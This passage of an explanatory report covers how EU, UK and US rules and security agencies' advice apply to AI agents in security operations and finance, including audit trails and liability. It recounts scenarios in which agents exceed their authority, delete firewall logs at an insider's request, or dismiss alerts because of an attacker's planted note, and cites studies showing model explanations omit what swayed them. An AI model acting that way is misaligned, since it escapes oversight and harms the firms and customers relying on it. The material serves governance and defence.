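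Most SOC agents will probably stay outside the high-risk category. The Act treats safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count, according to the Act's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (ai-act-law.eu). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, take the same approach, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

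The European Commission gives software that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as an example of a high-risk system, but an agent that could disconnect every server in the same building would not count as high-risk if its only purpose were cybersecurity. If a water company's security agent isolated the machine that controls water pressure, households could lose their supply, whatever the agent's official purpose.

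Most financial crime agents also fall outside the category. The law firm William Fry reports that, under the draft guidelines, a system whose main purpose is detecting fraud is not high-risk, and a system for detecting money laundering ordinarily isn't either. An exception applies to anti-money-laundering systems that also serve a linked high-risk purpose. If a bank used the same score to flag laundering and to refuse loans, the system would probably fall under this exception.

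A SOC agent that watches for dishonest employees may be more likely to count as high-risk. The list of high-risk uses includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, which could cover an agent that ranks staff by how likely they are to steal data.

The EU has weakened a staff training duty that does apply to ordinary SOC agents. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff using AI knew enough about it. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support that knowledge.

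### Duties in finance

The FCA has no rules specific to AI agents. Firms must apply its existing ones, including the Consumer Duty, which requires them to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. That duty matters when an agent freezes a customer's account, but is barely relevant when the agent isolates an employee's laptop.

Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, the FCA can also penalise a senior manager personally if the firm breaks a rule in their area and they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Someone therefore has to be able to explain why the agent had the authority it did, and a supplier's recommendation is unlikely to be enough. For companies in other sectors, the EU's NIS2 law requires management to approve and oversee security measures, and allows countries to hold managers liable.

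DORA, the EU's financial resilience law, deals most directly with outside suppliers. A financial firm that uses an outside technology provider remains fully responsible for meeting its own legal duties, even if the provider files incident reports on its behalf. Contracts for critical functions must give the firm the right to inspect the provider and a way to leave. The law does not specify which actions an agent may take without approval, so each firm has to decide that as part of managing its technology risks.

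Other financial supervisors have started to mention agents explicitly. In December 2025, FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed their authority or make decisions that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms track agents' actions and restrict what they can do, but created no new rules. A month earlier, Singapore's central bank had proposed guidelines on managing AI risks that also covered agents.

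### Advice from the security agencies

Six agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), produced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026), the US cyber agency, announced on 1 May. The paper tells organisations to set out in their policies who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risks. It also says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

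According to DIGIT, the NCSC wants a human to be accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and for the access it receives. CyberMaterial reports that the NCSC expects an organisation to assign, before deployment, who owns the agent, who approves its permissions, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can shut it down.

A company could quickly complete that list by entering the same manager's name all five times. The list is useful only if the people named have the time and technical access to do the work, including at night and on weekends.

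The NCSC published further interim advice on 20 August after several incidents in which AI models took unintended actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* says that formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the NCSC asked organisations in August to make each action attributable to a particular system or user. None of this advice is legally binding, but a regulator could reasonably ask why a company had ignored it.

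### What an audit trail must contain

An audit trail is a record, protected from alteration, of who or what did what, when and on what evidence. If an agent isolates the payment server, an investigator will need six kinds of information:

| Record | What it should contain | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who let the agent isolate servers, within what limits, and who or what started this task | Whether the agent exceeded its authority |
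| Evidence | The exact text the model received, including empty and failed searches | Whether it missed or misread something |
| Model and instructions | The model version, settings, instructions, saved lessons and tools | Whether a recent change caused the action |
| Action | The command, and the EDR software's own record of what happened | Whether the agent's report was accurate |
| Approval | Who approved the action, when, and what their screen showed | Whether the reviewer had a fair chance to refuse |
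| Reversal | Who reconnected the server, when, and what still didn't work | How long the harm lasted |

The audit trail has to contain a copy of the evidence, because repeating a search a month later may produce different results. It also has to record whose request or text led to each action, as well as which agent took it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which an attacker uses a procurement agent to approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change.

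The agent must not be able to edit the logs. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has permission to change those files. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

They also warn that long contexts produce very large logs. Finding the one misleading line in all that text is probably much harder than storing it. If an agent handles 3,000 alerts a day and each produces 100 KB of text, a year's logs come to about 110 GB, which fits on a laptop.

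How long to keep the records depends on the action. The AI Act's six-month minimum would be far too short for a US suspicious activity report, which banks must keep for five years. But the logs contain personal data and may reveal that a report exists, so the bank should limit who can read them.

### Why an agent's explanation isn't proof

According to the DRCF, the ICO wants organisations to record the reasons for decisions. An agent can easily write down reasons, but, as with the sanctions alerts, they may have little to do with how the model reached its verdict.

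Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave models a set of example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified it with plausible reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern.

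Models that reason at length before answering can also leave out what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an investigator can't assume that any given explanation is complete.

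A better method is to change the evidence and run the case again, as Torres and colleagues did with money-laundering alerts. Suppose an agent dismissed an alert that contained an attacker's false note about maintenance. The investigator could run the alert 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the agent dismissed it 18 times with the note and twice without, the note influenced the decision, even if the agent's explanation never mentioned it. Repeated runs are necessary because the same model can act differently on identical input.

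This test requires the original evidence, the instructions and the same version of the model. If the vendor has withdrawn that version, the investigator can only test a different one. A company buying an agent should therefore ask how long the vendor will keep old versions available.

### Is the organisation's liability enough?

*DRCF*, by the law firm Ashurst, emphasises the regulators' shared view that existing UK law already applies to agents and that businesses must adapt their governance. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* covers the same regulators' paper but emphasises that agents expose gaps in rules written for separate sectors.

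The case for existing law is fairly strong. The organisation chooses to use the agent and decides what it can access, so making the organisation liable gives it a reason to set sensible limits. A customer with a claim against the bank also doesn't have to work out which of four companies made the mistake. Even if nobody could have stopped an action once it began, somebody could have prevented it by refusing the agent permission. In the PocketOS case, for example, people had decided how much a single token could delete.

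Many legal duties depend on what a person knew or whether they acted reasonably. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to examine the evidence and the agent acts after ten, the analyst has done nothing wrong. The manager may also have taken reasonable steps by following the supplier's advice and testing the agent. In that case, the organisation may still have to pay, but no individual is legally at fault.

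In practice, the analyst may get the blame anyway. Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. Naming a human supervisor for every agent could make this worse if the supervisor has no real power to stop the agent.

Liability also works only if somebody discovers the harm. Industry respondents told the DRCF that monitoring every step is impractical, and suggested supervising outcomes instead. Supervising outcomes would work reasonably well for locked accounts and mistaken filings, which people tend to notice, but badly for dismissed alerts.

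Existing duties therefore seem adequate when an agent's action is visible and the law holds the organisation liable regardless of fault. They are weaker when liability depends on whether someone suspected or was aware of a problem, as when only an agent has seen evidence of a data breach. Lawmakers could fix this weakness by treating an organisation as knowing what its agent finds.
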